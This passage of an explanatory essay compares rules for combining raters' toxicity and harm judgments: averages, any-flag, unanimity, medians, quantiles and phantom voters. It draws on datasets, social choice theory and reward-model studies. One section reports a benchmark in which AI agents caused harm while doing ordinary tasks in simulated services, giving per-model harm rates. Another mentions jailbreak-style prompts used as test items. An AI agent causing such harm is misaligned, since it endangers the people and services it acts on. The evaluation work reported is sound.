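Two of the best-known sources of toxicity scores use the share of raters who called a comment toxic. One is Civil Comments, an archive of about two million comments from news sites. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google unit that also built Perspective, introduced a version with toxicity labels in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). The raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". According to the data description in notebook.community's *Conversations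 Toxicity Detection*, a comment's score is the share of raters who chose "very toxic" or "toxic". The two answers count equally, so the score drops most of what the raters reported about severity.

The number of raters varies from comment to comment. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives a range of 3 to 10, with up to thousands for some comments. Yue and Vance found that 66% of the comments in their sample had exactly four raters, and Jigsaw appears to have added more when the first four disagreed. Four raters can only produce scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A cut-off of 0.7 requires flags from three raters out of four, seven out of ten, or three out of three.

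Scores from small panels are also much less precise. Suppose 70% of all possible raters would flag a comment. The share among four raters drawn at random is typically off by 23 percentage points, compared with 14 points for ten raters and 1.4 for a thousand. In about 8% of four-rater panels, fewer than half the raters would flag the comment.

Perspective predicts such shares for unrated comments. According to its documentation, which the moderation tool ModsysML reproduces, 3 to 10 people tagged each training comment as toxic or not. If six out of ten tagged it as toxic, its label was 0.6. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a model that gives each comment a single number from 0 to 1, which they call a toxicity probability. Google is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, but much of the research on toxic conversations relies on its scores.

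### What a score of 0.7 means

A Perspective score of 0.7 is a prediction that about seven in ten people similar to the raters behind the training data would call the comment toxic. It does not mean that the comment's severity is 7 out of 10. The documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, gives "You are an idiot" as a comment that might score 0.8. The insult is mild, but most people agree that it is toxic.

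The share of raters who flag a comment is easy to confuse with the comment's severity. Packt's *What is in the data?*, a guide to the Civil Comments data, describes the share as the "degree of toxicity" and a score of 1 as maximum toxicity. Under the threshold model, a score of 1 means only that the comment has reached the most lenient rater's threshold. In the five-rater example, items of severity 6 and 8.9 both score 0.8, and every item from 9 upward scores 1.

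The share still ranks items correctly, apart from ties, if the same raters judge everything and disagree only about thresholds. If they disagree about categories, even the ranking becomes doubtful. Seven of ten raters might find one comment vicious and three find it harmless, while another comment gets the same 0.7 because all ten were unsure about a mild insult.

Jigsaw later collected judgments of severity separately. It acknowledged in the description of a competition on rating severity that each person "may have their own bar for toxicity" and that majority votes discard meaningful information. Expert raters saw two comments at a time and marked the more toxic one. A strict rater and a lenient one can give the same answer because the comparison doesn't involve a threshold. The answers rank the comments but don't show where any rater would draw the line.

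The share also depends on what the raters saw. The original Civil Comments raters saw each comment alone. Yue and Vance compared those raters' labels for about 9,900 replies with labels from other raters who could also read the comment above. By the original labels, 7.2% of the replies were toxic, compared with only 1.2% by the new ones. The two groups were made up of different people, so context may not explain the whole gap.

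Choosing a cut-off for Perspective scores also means choosing a quantile of the raters' thresholds. The documentation suggests that a platform with few moderators might hold back only comments that score 0.9 or higher. This limits the moderators' workload, but it also moves the line to about the 90% quantile, where only the most lenient tenth of raters would still object to action. A platform that raised its cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 because it was short of staff would also tolerate more harm.

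### Extreme scores and exaggeration

One extreme rater can change a decision based on the mean. For the item at 5.1, the five scores are 8.1, 6.1, 5.1, 4.1 and 1.1, and their mean of 4.9 falls just short of the cut-off. If the strictest rater enters 10 instead of 8.1, the median stays at 5.1, but the mean rises to 5.28 and the platform acts. The effect is the same whether the rater misread the item or wanted to force its removal.

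If raters know the cut-off and care only about the decision, they all have a reason to exaggerate. The three who want action would enter 10 and the two who don't would enter 0, for a mean of 6. When every score is either 0 or 10, the mean is ten times the share of raters who want action. A cut-off of 5 then amounts to a majority vote, so averaging gives the same decision as the median rule.

Defenders of the mean can answer that most paid raters have little reason to do this. They usually don't know the cut-off or one another's scores, and they have no stake in the comment. The danger is greater when the raters belong to the community whose posts they judge. Larger panels also limit the damage. On a scale from 0 to 10, one of n raters can move the mean by at most 10/n points, which is 2 points with five raters and 0.1 with a hundred.

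Platforms can also drop the highest and lowest scores before averaging. In the example, this leaves 6.1, 5.1 and 4.1, with a mean of 5.1, and the strictest rater's exaggeration no longer affects the mean. But trimming discards sincere extreme scores too, and one reason to average is to give weight to strong judgments. If the platform keeps trimming, it ends up with the median.

### Equal steps on the scale

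A mean treats the steps between ratings as equal, but the words "slightly", "moderately" and "very" don't guarantee that they are. If "very toxic" is coded as 4 instead of 3, because the step up from "moderately" seems twice as large as the earlier ones, the mean for the tweet about the "weirdo" rises from 1.8 to 2.2. That moves it above the 2 for "moderately toxic", although no rater has changed their rating. The median stays at "moderately toxic", and the share of flags stays at 0.6.

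Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) discuss this objection in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* They accept that the median is the standard choice for ordered categories, but point out how much information it can discard. Suppose six people rate a statement "false" and four give it the lowest rating, "pants on fire", while another statement gets six ratings of "false" and four of "true". Both have the same median and the same most common rating, though the second clearly seems more truthful. Roitero and colleagues argue that the labels on a sensible scale are roughly equally spaced, and that a slider from 0 to 100 comes even closer to equal spacing.

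Roitero and colleagues also tested the rules on 180 statements by American and Australian politicians. Ten crowdworkers judged how truthful each statement was on each of three scales, with 3, 6 and 101 levels. The workers agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.07 and 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, their mean scores broadly followed the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. The median did worse, and the most common rating tended to make false statements look true. The researchers judged this from charts and gave no figure for the mean's advantage.

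Part of that advantage may come from the mean's finer resolution. On a three-level scale scored 0, 1 and 2, the median of ten ratings can take only five values, while the mean can take 21. Averaging would also give finer resolution for harm ratings on short scales.

The result is otherwise weak evidence about harm. The workers were estimating something that fact-checkers had investigated, so it was reasonable to treat their differences as errors that averaging would reduce. But two people who disagree over whether a petty insult is harmful may both be reporting their standards accurately. The mean is then a compromise between two standards, not a better estimate of a fact. A theorem in social choice theory does single out adding up people's scores, but only if a point means the same amount for everyone.

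### Strict and lenient panels

In most datasets, different people rate different items, so an item can look worse on either kind of average merely because it went to stricter raters. Suppose only three of the five raters see the item at 5.1. The three strictest would all flag it and give it a mean score of 6.4, while only one of the three most lenient would flag it, and their mean score would be 3.4.

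Assigning raters at random prevents the platform from consistently sending some kinds of comment to stricter people, and larger panels reduce the remaining effect of who is chosen. In a large pool whose thresholds are as spread out as those of the five raters, this effect typically puts the mean score off by 1.2 points with four raters and 0.7 with ten. A classifier can average out some of it by learning from many similar comments that went to different panels.

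None of this helps if the whole pool is stricter or more lenient than the people the platform serves. Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. A Jigsaw team that included Kivlichan, Rosen and Vasserman had three pools of American raters label the same comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ and one identified as neither. The raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to the labels. Adding raters from one of these pools would estimate that pool's average more precisely, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to another pool's average.

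## Following the strictest rater

Under the any-flag rule, a platform follows its strictest rater and acts as soon as one person flags an item. In the five-rater example, the platform would remove an item of severity 3 even though four of the raters would leave it alone and the mean of the five scores is only 2.8.

In *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese*, Leite, Silva and colleagues (2020) applied this rule to 21,000 tweets, each labelled by three volunteers. They argued that if a post makes anyone uncomfortable, a system should treat it as toxic to some degree. Counting a tweet as toxic if at least one volunteer flagged it classified 44% of the tweets as toxic. Requiring two flags would have cut that to 21%, and requiring all three to 7%. They thought the rule was risky for systems that punish or block posts automatically, but useful for systems that alert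 a human moderator.

### Why one objection might be enough

The usual argument for a strict rule is that a platform can restore a comment it wrongly removed, though the author has lost something in the meantime, but may be unable to undo the harm from leaving up a credible threat or someone's home address. *TherapyGym* (2026), a test of therapy chatbots, tunes its automatic judge to catch as many violations as possible on the similar grounds that a missed violation is clinically far worse than a needless flag. This reasoning supports a strict line in general, but not following the strictest rater in particular, because a platform could also get a strict line by lowering the cut-off on an average.

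A better reason to follow a single rater is that this person may be the only one on the panel who is exposed to the harm. Suppose a coded insult targets a group that makes up 10% of the rater pool, and only members of the group recognize it. A random panel of five includes at least one group member 41% of the time, so the any-flag rule catches the insult that often. A majority vote needs at least three group members and catches it less than 1% of the time.

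Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that if most annotators are insensitive to antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, AI systems trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how developers label data, adds that a system scored against majority labels can look accurate while working badly for the people the majority outvoted.

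### Maximin and reasonable complaints

Two ideas from political philosophy also give great weight to a single person. John Rawls's maximin principle favors the arrangement in which the worst-off person does best. T. M. Scanlon holds that a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. On his view, each person's complaint needs its own answer, and adding up small benefits to many other people doesn't answer it.

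The any-flag rule resembles maximin because both depend only on the most extreme case. But a harm rating doesn't measure anyone's welfare. Tan and colleagues point out that such ratings are judgments about whether something meets a particular standard, and that their connection to welfare is "many steps removed". The strictest rater may score a comment 9 because they think it is very harmful to other people, without being hurt by it themselves, and the person it hurts most may not be on the panel.

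Maximin also applies to the people who lose when a platform acts. Suppose a crude post mildly upsets some readers, but its author is asking for help in a crisis. If the platform removes the post, the worst-off person is probably the author, so maximin favors leaving it up. Maximin supports the any-flag rule only if, for every flagged item, acting leaves the worst-off person better off than not acting would.

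Scanlon's view supports a veto for people with a good claim. Tan and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes copyrighted stories, which most users would enjoy. They suggest that copyright holders could have a veto, however strongly or weakly they dislike the system, because respecting people means taking their claims to their own work seriously. A flag without a reason doesn't show the platform whether the complaint behind it is reasonable, and the person who wrote the flagged post may have a complaint too.

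This suggests that one flag should be enough to start a review but not to decide its outcome. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, uses a similar procedure. Three AI models label each answer. If they split two to one, a fourth model reviews the answer, and people inspect 40% of these cases, compared with 20% of the unanimous ones.

A platform that accepts Rawls's or Scanlon's view could still reject the any-flag rule. Tan and colleagues distinguish the standard for judging an outcome from the procedure for reaching it. A procedure that always defers to the strictest rater may serve the worst-off badly if many of the flags are mistakes.

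### Stricter with every added rater

Suppose each rater wrongly flags a harmless item 5% of the time, independently of the others. All n raters let the item pass with probability 0.95ⁿ, so at least one flags it with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which rises quickly as the panel grows.

The rule becomes stricter as the panel grows even if nobody makes mistakes, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone very strict. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the lowest of n thresholds averages 10/(n + 1).

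| Raters | Harmless items with at least one mistaken flag | Average lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.1 |

Adding raters makes the result more reliable under most rules, but when a platform follows the strictest rater, hiring more raters also lowers the severity at which it draws the line, even if it didn't intend to.

Panel size can even vary within a single dataset. In *Detecting Sexism in German Online Newspaper Comments with Open-Source Text Embeddings*, Bremm, Blaneck and colleagues (2024) worked with 7,984 comments, each labelled by four to ten annotators. One task in the competition they entered was to predict whether at least one annotator had called a comment sexist. If each annotator independently had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless comment, at least one would flag it 19% of the time on a panel of four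 and 40% of the time on a panel of ten. Two equally mild comments could therefore get different labels just because more people had read one of them.

Real mistakes are not independent or evenly spread. If raters all misjudge the same confusing items, their mistaken flags overlap, and the number of wrongly flagged items grows more slowly than in the table. But one unreliable rater can make the results for a whole set unusable. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) had physicians check AI answers to clinical questions for unsafe overconfidence. In one comparison, 9.1% of answers were unsafe by majority and 12.1% if any one physician's flag was enough, a modest difference. But Afrasyab had excluded one physician's ratings of a set of answers because that physician had flagged 87.8% of them, after flagging only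 5.8% of an earlier set. Had those ratings been included, at least 87.8% of the set would have counted as unsafe under the any-flag rule.

In the Brazilian data, 4,831 tweets had a flag from only one of their three volunteers, and mistakes probably don't explain all of these lone flags. If each volunteer wrongly flagged 5% of harmless tweets, mistakes would produce at most about 2,800 lone flags, even if every tweet were harmless. Mistakes could account for all 4,831 only if the rate were about 12%. That rate is possible for volunteers who each labelled 1,500 tweets, so we can't tell from the counts how many of the lone flags were worth following.

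### Two flags or a repeated flag

One fix is to require flags from two raters. Another is to ask the rater who flagged an item to judge it again later, and to act only if they flag it a second time. The next table shows how often each rule would lead to action on a harmless item, again assuming a 5% error rate and independent mistakes.

| Raters | Any flag | Flags from two raters | One rater's repeated flag |
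|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 8.6% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% | 22% |

Requiring two flags works well against mistakes in small panels, but it loses much of the benefit of the any-flag rule. In the coded-insult example, only 8% of five-person panels include two members of the targeted group, so a two-flag rule would miss most of the cases that a single flag catches. The two-flag rule also still becomes stricter as the panel grows. Only requiring flags from a set share of the raters, such as 20%, would prevent that.

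Repeated flags protect the lone rater much better. If a member of the targeted group flags the insult 90% of the time, they flag it twice 81% of the time. The platform also only has to ask again about flagged items. Collecting repeat judgments is already practical on a small scale. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, annotators rejudged one comment from an earlier batch in most sessions. This measures each annotator's consistency but leaves nearly all their flags unconfirmed.

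Having raters judge the same conversation twice removes only the mistakes they don't repeat. The raters in the DICES data who misunderstood their task would probably flag the same conversations again, so the platform also needs to check whether raters understood the instructions.

### The strictest group's typical judgment

A platform can also sort its raters into groups, take a majority vote within each group, and act if any group votes to flag. This protects a group that the overall majority would outvote, without letting one careless person decide. With four groups of five raters and the same 5% error rate, the platform would act on about 0.5% of harmless items. If any of the 20 raters could trigger action alone, it would act on 64%.

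Small groups can still look strict by chance. Suppose the groups are identical, with 30% of the people in each willing to flag an item. With five raters per group, at least one of four groups votes to flag it about half the time, compared with less than 1% of the time with 51 raters per group. The variant therefore needs many raters in each group, and every extra group makes it stricter.

Someone also has to choose the groups. Following the strictest group doesn't protect people whom an item harms for a reason that none of the groups captures, or a minority within a group. The strictest group also may not be the one at risk. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators whom a harm would affect most directly, which fits the argument from exposure better than following whichever group objects.

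Oesterling and colleagues propose a version that works with rules instead of votes. They fitted one of their Annotator Policy Models to each demographic group's majority labels in the DICES data. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The researchers suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's model. A conversation would then count as unsafe if it matched any of the combined rules.

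This proposal has the advantage that a group's rule can apply to new conversations that none of its members have rated. But the models can only contain reasons to call something unsafe, so each added group can make the combined model stricter and none can make it more lenient. A rule that reflects a misunderstanding of the task would affect every similar conversation. Oesterling and colleagues describe their proposal as a way to model people inclusively, not as an aggregation rule to replace majority vote. They suggest that social choice theory could provide a fair way to combine the groups.

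### How datasets use the rule now

Few datasets let one flag decide the main label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use a majority vote, 27 that bring in more annotators and 9 that discard disputed items. It puts the Brazilian tweets in a remaining category of 12.

Some recent projects use the rule for a narrower purpose. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four annotators labelled the same 158 segments of Punjabi songs. One annotator's doubt was enough to mark a segment as uncertain, but a toxic label required at least two votes. A tie counted as toxic because that was the "more conservative outcome".

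The choice of rule can change a safety result more than the choice of AI system does. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents would cause harm while carrying out ordinary requests in simulated online services. Two AI judges assessed each attempt, and the main results count an attempt as harmful only if both judges rated it harmful.

| Agent | Harmful according to both judges | Harmful according to either judge |
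|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 60.8% |

The average harm rate rises from 19.2% to 43.1% if one judge is enough to count an attempt as harmful. The agents stay in the same order, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any of the percentages. The figures don't show which rule is closer to the truth, because when the judges disagree, one may have missed a harm or the other may have raised a false alarm.

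### When every rater must agree

Unlike the any-flag rule, a unanimity rule follows the most lenient rater, so it becomes more lenient as the panel grows. If each rater independently flags a seriously harmful item 90% of the time, a panel of three will flag it unanimously 73% of the time, a panel of five 59% and a panel of ten 35%.

If a comment is labeled sexist only when all raters agree that it is, a single lenient rater can decide the label. Bremm and colleagues describe a comment that nine of ten annotators called sexist, three of them giving it the highest severity score. Under this rule it counts as not sexist, because the tenth annotator disagreed.

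Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, chose unanimity for a classifier that detects unsafe text in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. They started with four candidate AI models to label 138,000 forum comments. One of them, Llama 2, called nearly every text unsafe. On 200 difficult texts that the team had labelled by hand, 73.0% of the texts it flagged were unsafe, hardly better than the 71.5% it would have got by flagging everything. Llama 2 would have determined almost every label under an any-flag rule, and Foo and Khoo dropped it.

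Foo and Khoo then compared two rules for the remaining three models, a two-thirds majority and full agreement. Fewer texts met the full-agreement rule, but their labels matched the hand-made ones better. They chose full agreement because they were building a dataset from scratch and accuracy was their priority. But part of the gain in accuracy comes from scoring labels only on texts where the models agreed, which leaves out many of the harder ones.

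Foo and Khoo trained LionGuard's main classifier only on the 99,597 texts that all three models had labelled the same way, and left out the other 28%. This avoids teaching the classifier that disputed texts are safe, but gives it no examples of the borderline cases where thresholds differ. *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety benchmark for finance, medicine and law, likewise keeps only items on which three experts agree.

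Other teams handle split votes differently. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of AI medical advice, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues count an error as severe only if all the raters do, and otherwise move it down one level. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) has seven AI judges vote on each response, and counts it as safe if none votes "harmful" and as harmful if at least five do. It discards responses with one to four "harmful" votes, so a single judge can keep a response out of the safe set.

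*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images, requests and AI responses, keeps the disputed items. It sorts the votes of three AI judges into five levels, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe. When the researchers checked these levels against a separate set of labelled examples, the share of unsafe items rose at every step. The split votes therefore carried information about harm. Both unanimity and the any-flag rule lose that information because they treat one unsafe vote the same as two.

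## Using the median or another quantile

A quantile rule ranks raters from strictest to most lenient and applies the threshold of the rater at a chosen rank. The any-flag rule, majority vote and unanimity are all quantile rules, but other ranks are possible. If five raters have thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, a platform that acts on two flags draws the line at 4, and one that waits for four flags draws it at 6.

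The same rules work with severity scores. A platform can act when the second-highest score reaches the cut-off. If every rater flags whatever they score at or above the cut-off, this is the same as requiring two flags.

The best argument for these rules, and for the median in particular, is that one extreme rater usually can't move the line far. Whatever any one of the five raters does, the median stays between 4 and 6. It would take three raters moving together to bring it to either 0 or 10. Other quantiles are easier to move in one direction than the other. Under the two-flag rule, two raters can move the line to 0, but it takes four to move it to 10.

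The median is less stable than the mean when raters split into two camps. If three raters have a threshold of 1 and two have a threshold of 9, the median is 1 and the mean is 4.2. If one of the three moves to 9, the median jumps to 9, while the mean rises to 5.8.

Quantile rules also use only the order of the scores, which is why recoding "very toxic" as 4 raised the mean for the "weirdo" tweet but not its median. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) proved that only quantile rules are immune to such changes in a grading scale, given a few basic conditions. The result assumes that all judges share the scale. If each judge's scale could stretch differently, no rule meeting those conditions would give consistent results.

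### Why exaggeration doesn't pay

Suppose the platform asks each rater for a threshold and uses the median as its line, and each rater wants the line as near as possible to their own threshold. In the example, the line is at 5. The rater at 4 would like it lower, but reporting 0 changes nothing, because two reports are still below 5 and two are above. Reporting a number above 5 would move the line up, further from 4. The same is true for the rater at 2. The raters at 6 and 9 would like the line higher, but a false report from either one could only lower it or leave it at 5. The rater at 5 already has the line they want, so nobody can gain by reporting a false threshold.

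Averaging does reward false reports, even from the rater at 5, who can bring the mean from 5.2 to exactly 5 by reporting 4.

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey of voting theory, points out that the argument also works for every other quantile and for groups of raters who coordinate. To lower the line, a group needs a rater whose threshold is at or above the line to report a number below it. The line then moves further from that rater's own threshold.

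Raters may have other aims, such as getting one particular comment removed. Balinski and Laraki therefore also counted the judges who could raise a grade and those who could lower it. With five judges, all five may be able to move a mean in either direction, for a total of ten. Under a quantile rule, the total is never more than six, and no other kind of rule has a lower maximum. With the median, at most three judges can move the grade in either direction. Under the any-flag rule, where the highest score decides, all five can raise it.

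Raters can still benefit from exaggerating if the platform ranks items against each other. Suppose moderators have time to review only one of two comments, and one rater scores comment X at 6 and comment Y at 5. The other two raters give X scores of 4 and 9, and Y scores of 7 and 8. The medians are 6 for X and 7 for Y, so the moderators review Y. If the first rater enters 9 for X instead, its median rises to 9 and the moderators review X. Balinski and Laraki proved that no grading rule can prevent this entirely. Under a quantile rule, though, a rater who can push X up in such a case can't also push Y down.

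Similar problems arise when developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates how much each labeler values each feature of an answer, then takes the median across labelers for each feature. Labelers can still gain something by exaggerating, mainly because the estimates are uncertain and the method uses a pessimistic value from the range of uncertainty.

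### Phantom voters

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules that resist exaggeration in this way, treat everyone alike and are efficient. A rule is efficient if it never picks a threshold when another would suit some raters better and none worse. These are exactly the rules that take the median of the n reported thresholds together with n − 1 fixed numbers. The fixed numbers are called phantom voters because they work like extra ballots that never change.

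Five raters need four phantoms, which are fixed thresholds added to the raters' own before taking the median. A phantom at 0 has the same effect as a rater who flags everything, and a phantom at 10 has the same effect as one who flags almost nothing.

| Phantoms | All nine numbers in order | Median | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, **2**, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 2 | Any flag |
| Three at 0, one at 10 | 0, 0, 0, 2, **4**, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 4 | Two flags |
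| Two at 0, two at 10 | 0, 0, 2, 4, **5**, 6, 9, 10, 10 | 5 | Majority vote |
| One at 0, three at 10 | 0, 2, 4, 5, **6**, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | Four flags |
| Four at 10 | 2, 4, 5, 6, **9**, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9 | Unanimity |

Each time the platform moves a phantom from 10 to 0, the line shifts to the next stricter rater's threshold. The platform can therefore choose any quantile without giving raters a reason to misreport their thresholds.

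The platform can also place the phantoms in the middle of the scale. If all four are at 3, the line is at 3 by default and moves only if the raters' thresholds are all above 3 or all below it.

Spreading the phantoms evenly, at 2, 4, 6 and 8, gives a result closer to the mean. For thresholds of 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9, the ordinary median is 2 and the mean is 4.8, but the median with these phantoms is 4. This rule might suit a platform that prefers averaging but worries that raters will exaggerate.

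Two arguments support keeping the phantoms at the ends, which leaves only the quantile rules. Balinski and Laraki require the final grade to rise whenever every judge raises theirs, and phantoms in the middle can prevent this. *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* (Saporiti, 2006) makes a different assumption about people's preferences. For thresholds, the assumption is that if one rater prefers the higher of two lines, every more lenient rater does too. Under this assumption, only quantile rules treat raters alike, respect a unanimous choice and resist misreporting.

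Businesses have used quantiles other than the median. From 1954, the Iranian Oil Consortium set Iran's yearly oil output at the highest level that members with at least 70% of the shares had matched or exceeded in their votes. This is roughly the 30% quantile of the members' votes, weighted by their shares.

### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki's majority judgment applies the median to elections and competitions. Each judge gives every candidate a grade in words, such as "Excellent" or "Good", and the candidate's overall grade is the median. With an even number of judges, the lower of the two middle grades counts. If two candidates tie, the organizers remove one copy of the shared grade from each, find the new medians and repeat until the medians differ.

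In Kumar and colleagues' paper, a tweet about "a weirdo making memes" received ratings of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose another tweet received 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Both have a median of 2. Removing one 2 from each breaks the tie, because the lower of the two middle ratings is then 1 for the first tweet and 2 for the second, so the second ranks as more toxic.

Balinski and Laraki base their case for the middle grade on Francis Galton's 1907 argument that a majority would condemn any other estimate as too high or too low. In the five-rater example, three raters would want a stricter line than the mean of 5.2, but no majority would want to move the line from the median of 5 in either direction. The median also has the smallest total distance from the raters' thresholds, 9 points compared with 9.2 for the mean.

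The method was tried at a French wine competition in 2006, where 60 judges, in juries of up to five, tasted 1,247 wines. The scale had five grades, but the judges used just three of them 97% of the time. A preliminary evaluation was favorable but recommended a longer scale. Ratings on short toxicity scales could cluster in the same way, and if many comments share a median, the tie-break determines much of the ranking.

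A known failure of majority judgment is that extra votes can have the opposite effect to the one the voters want. Suppose three raters give comment A scores of 2, 7 and 9, and comment B scores of 5, 6 and 6. A ranks as more harmful, with a median of 7 against 6. Two more raters then join. Both consider A worse and score A at 3 and B at 1. The median falls to 3 for A and 5 for B, so B now ranks as more harmful. Voting theorists call this a failure of participation, because the two raters would have got the ranking they wanted by not voting. This failure can't happen if the platform compares each item with a fixed cut-off, since an extra score above the cut-off never prevents action.

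Majority judgment also takes little account of how strongly people feel. Scores of 10, 10, 4, 4 and 4 have the same median as five scores of 4. An intense minority can still prevail in some comparisons. Suppose two raters give comment A a 10 and comment B a 0, while the other three consider B slightly worse, scoring A at 6, 3 and 3 and B at 7, 4 and 4. A has a median of 6 and B has a median of 4, so A ranks as more harmful even though most raters consider B worse. This result depends on where the majority's scores fall. If all three had scored A at 3 and B at 4, B would have ranked as more harmful.

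### Protecting a minority with a lower quantile

The main objection to the median is that it can ignore almost half of the raters, however grave the harm they report. If 50 people out of 101 give a comment a 10 and the other 51 give it a 4, the median is 4. The 50 might be the people the comment threatens. The median limits the influence of extreme raters, but a score of 10 doesn't show whether the rater is exaggerating or has noticed something the others missed.

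Defenders of quantile rules can reply that the platform doesn't have to use the median. If it uses the 10% quantile, flags from 10% of its raters are enough, even if the other 90% disagree.

The coded insult from the previous section shows how this could work. Suppose the targeted 10% of raters again flag it 90% of the time, everyone else flags it by mistake 5% of the time, and all raters wrongly flag harmless items 5% of the time. On average, 13.5% of raters then flag the insult and 5% flag a harmless item. A 10% requirement lies between these two rates, but in small panels the share of raters who flag an item varies too much to separate the two reliably.

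| Raters | Flags needed | Acts on the coded insult | Acts on a harmless item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 77% | 40% |
| 50 | 5 | 82% | 10% |
| 200 | 20 | 94% | 0.3% |

The 10% rule is the same as the any-flag rule when there are ten raters, so it produces just as many false alarms. With 200 raters, it catches most of the insults and acts on almost nothing harmless. Most of the datasets described so far have three to ten raters per item, which is too few for a low quantile to work well.

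A low quantile doesn't protect every minority. If the targeted group made up only 3% of the pool, about 7.5% of raters would flag the insult, short of the 10% needed to remove it, and a larger panel would be more likely to miss it. A small group can also abuse the rule, since any five of the 50 raters could get a comment removed by agreeing to flag it. The platform still has to choose the quantile, and that choice depends largely on how much worse it considers a missed harm than a wrong removal.

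### Low quantiles in AI training

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an early test of a low quantile. Reward models learn from people's comparisons to score an AI system's answers. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, while the paper's model estimates a range of scores to reflect the different people or standards behind the comparisons. A developer can then judge an answer by the low end of its range instead of the average.

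Suppose one answer has an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a second has an average of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The second ranks higher by average score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 1% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations below the average, which is about −0.2 for the first answer and −0.8 for the second. The first answer ranks higher by this quantile because the objections to the second are more serious. Higher scores mean better answers, so a low quantile reflects the most critical judgments, much like following a very strict rater.

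Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, each with one safe and one harmful answer. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, or how often a model preferred the answer people chose as more helpful in ordinary conversations. One version of their model described each range of scores with a bell curve, and another divided the scores into categories.

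| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse model with categories chose the harmful answer about half as often as the standard model did, but was 2 percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. Switching from the average to the 1% quantile within the same model reduced harmful choices by more, from 32.1% to 13.4%, and left helpfulness accuracy unchanged.

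This experiment is only indirect evidence about strict and lenient raters, because the disagreement in the data was between objectives, not thresholds. In half of the comparisons, the preferred answer was the more helpful one, and in the other half it was the less harmful one. The researchers also used GPT-3.5, an AI model, to relabel half of the data by the opposite objective, so that the reward model couldn't infer from the prompt which objective applied. Helpfulness and harmlessness can rank the same two answers in opposite orders, so this is closer to category disagreement. A 1% quantile is also nearly a veto, so the experiment provides little evidence about more moderate quantiles such as 20% or 30%.

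Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, tried a less extreme quantile on the same task. They trained a varied set of reward models, each meant to fit a different group's preferences, and judged answers by the 10% quantile of the set's scores. Using this quantile instead of the average cut harmful choices from 17.6% to 15.0% and lowered helpfulness accuracy from 66.1% to 65.7%. The standard model's rate of harmful choices was 25.1%, so most of the improvement came from using a varied set of models.

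They also applied the 10% quantile to an older method that treats conflicting preferences as random errors around a single shared view. Harmful choices barely fell, from 28.3% to 27.8%, while helpfulness accuracy dropped from 67.5% to 50.4%, about the same as guessing. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest that this method estimates the range of scores badly. Using a low quantile depends on estimating the spread of opinions well, and the few people at the low end are the hardest to estimate.

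Separate ranges for each answer also don't show whose scores are low. Over a series of decisions, the ranges would look the same whether one group lost every time or a different group lost each time. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues avoid this by keeping each reward model whole.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many prominent systems reduce each comparison to its majority label before training and treat the other votes as noise. A 51% majority and a unanimous vote then look identical, so a developer who has kept only the labels can't switch to a lower, stricter quantile without asking people again.

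## Correcting for each rater's strictness before combining

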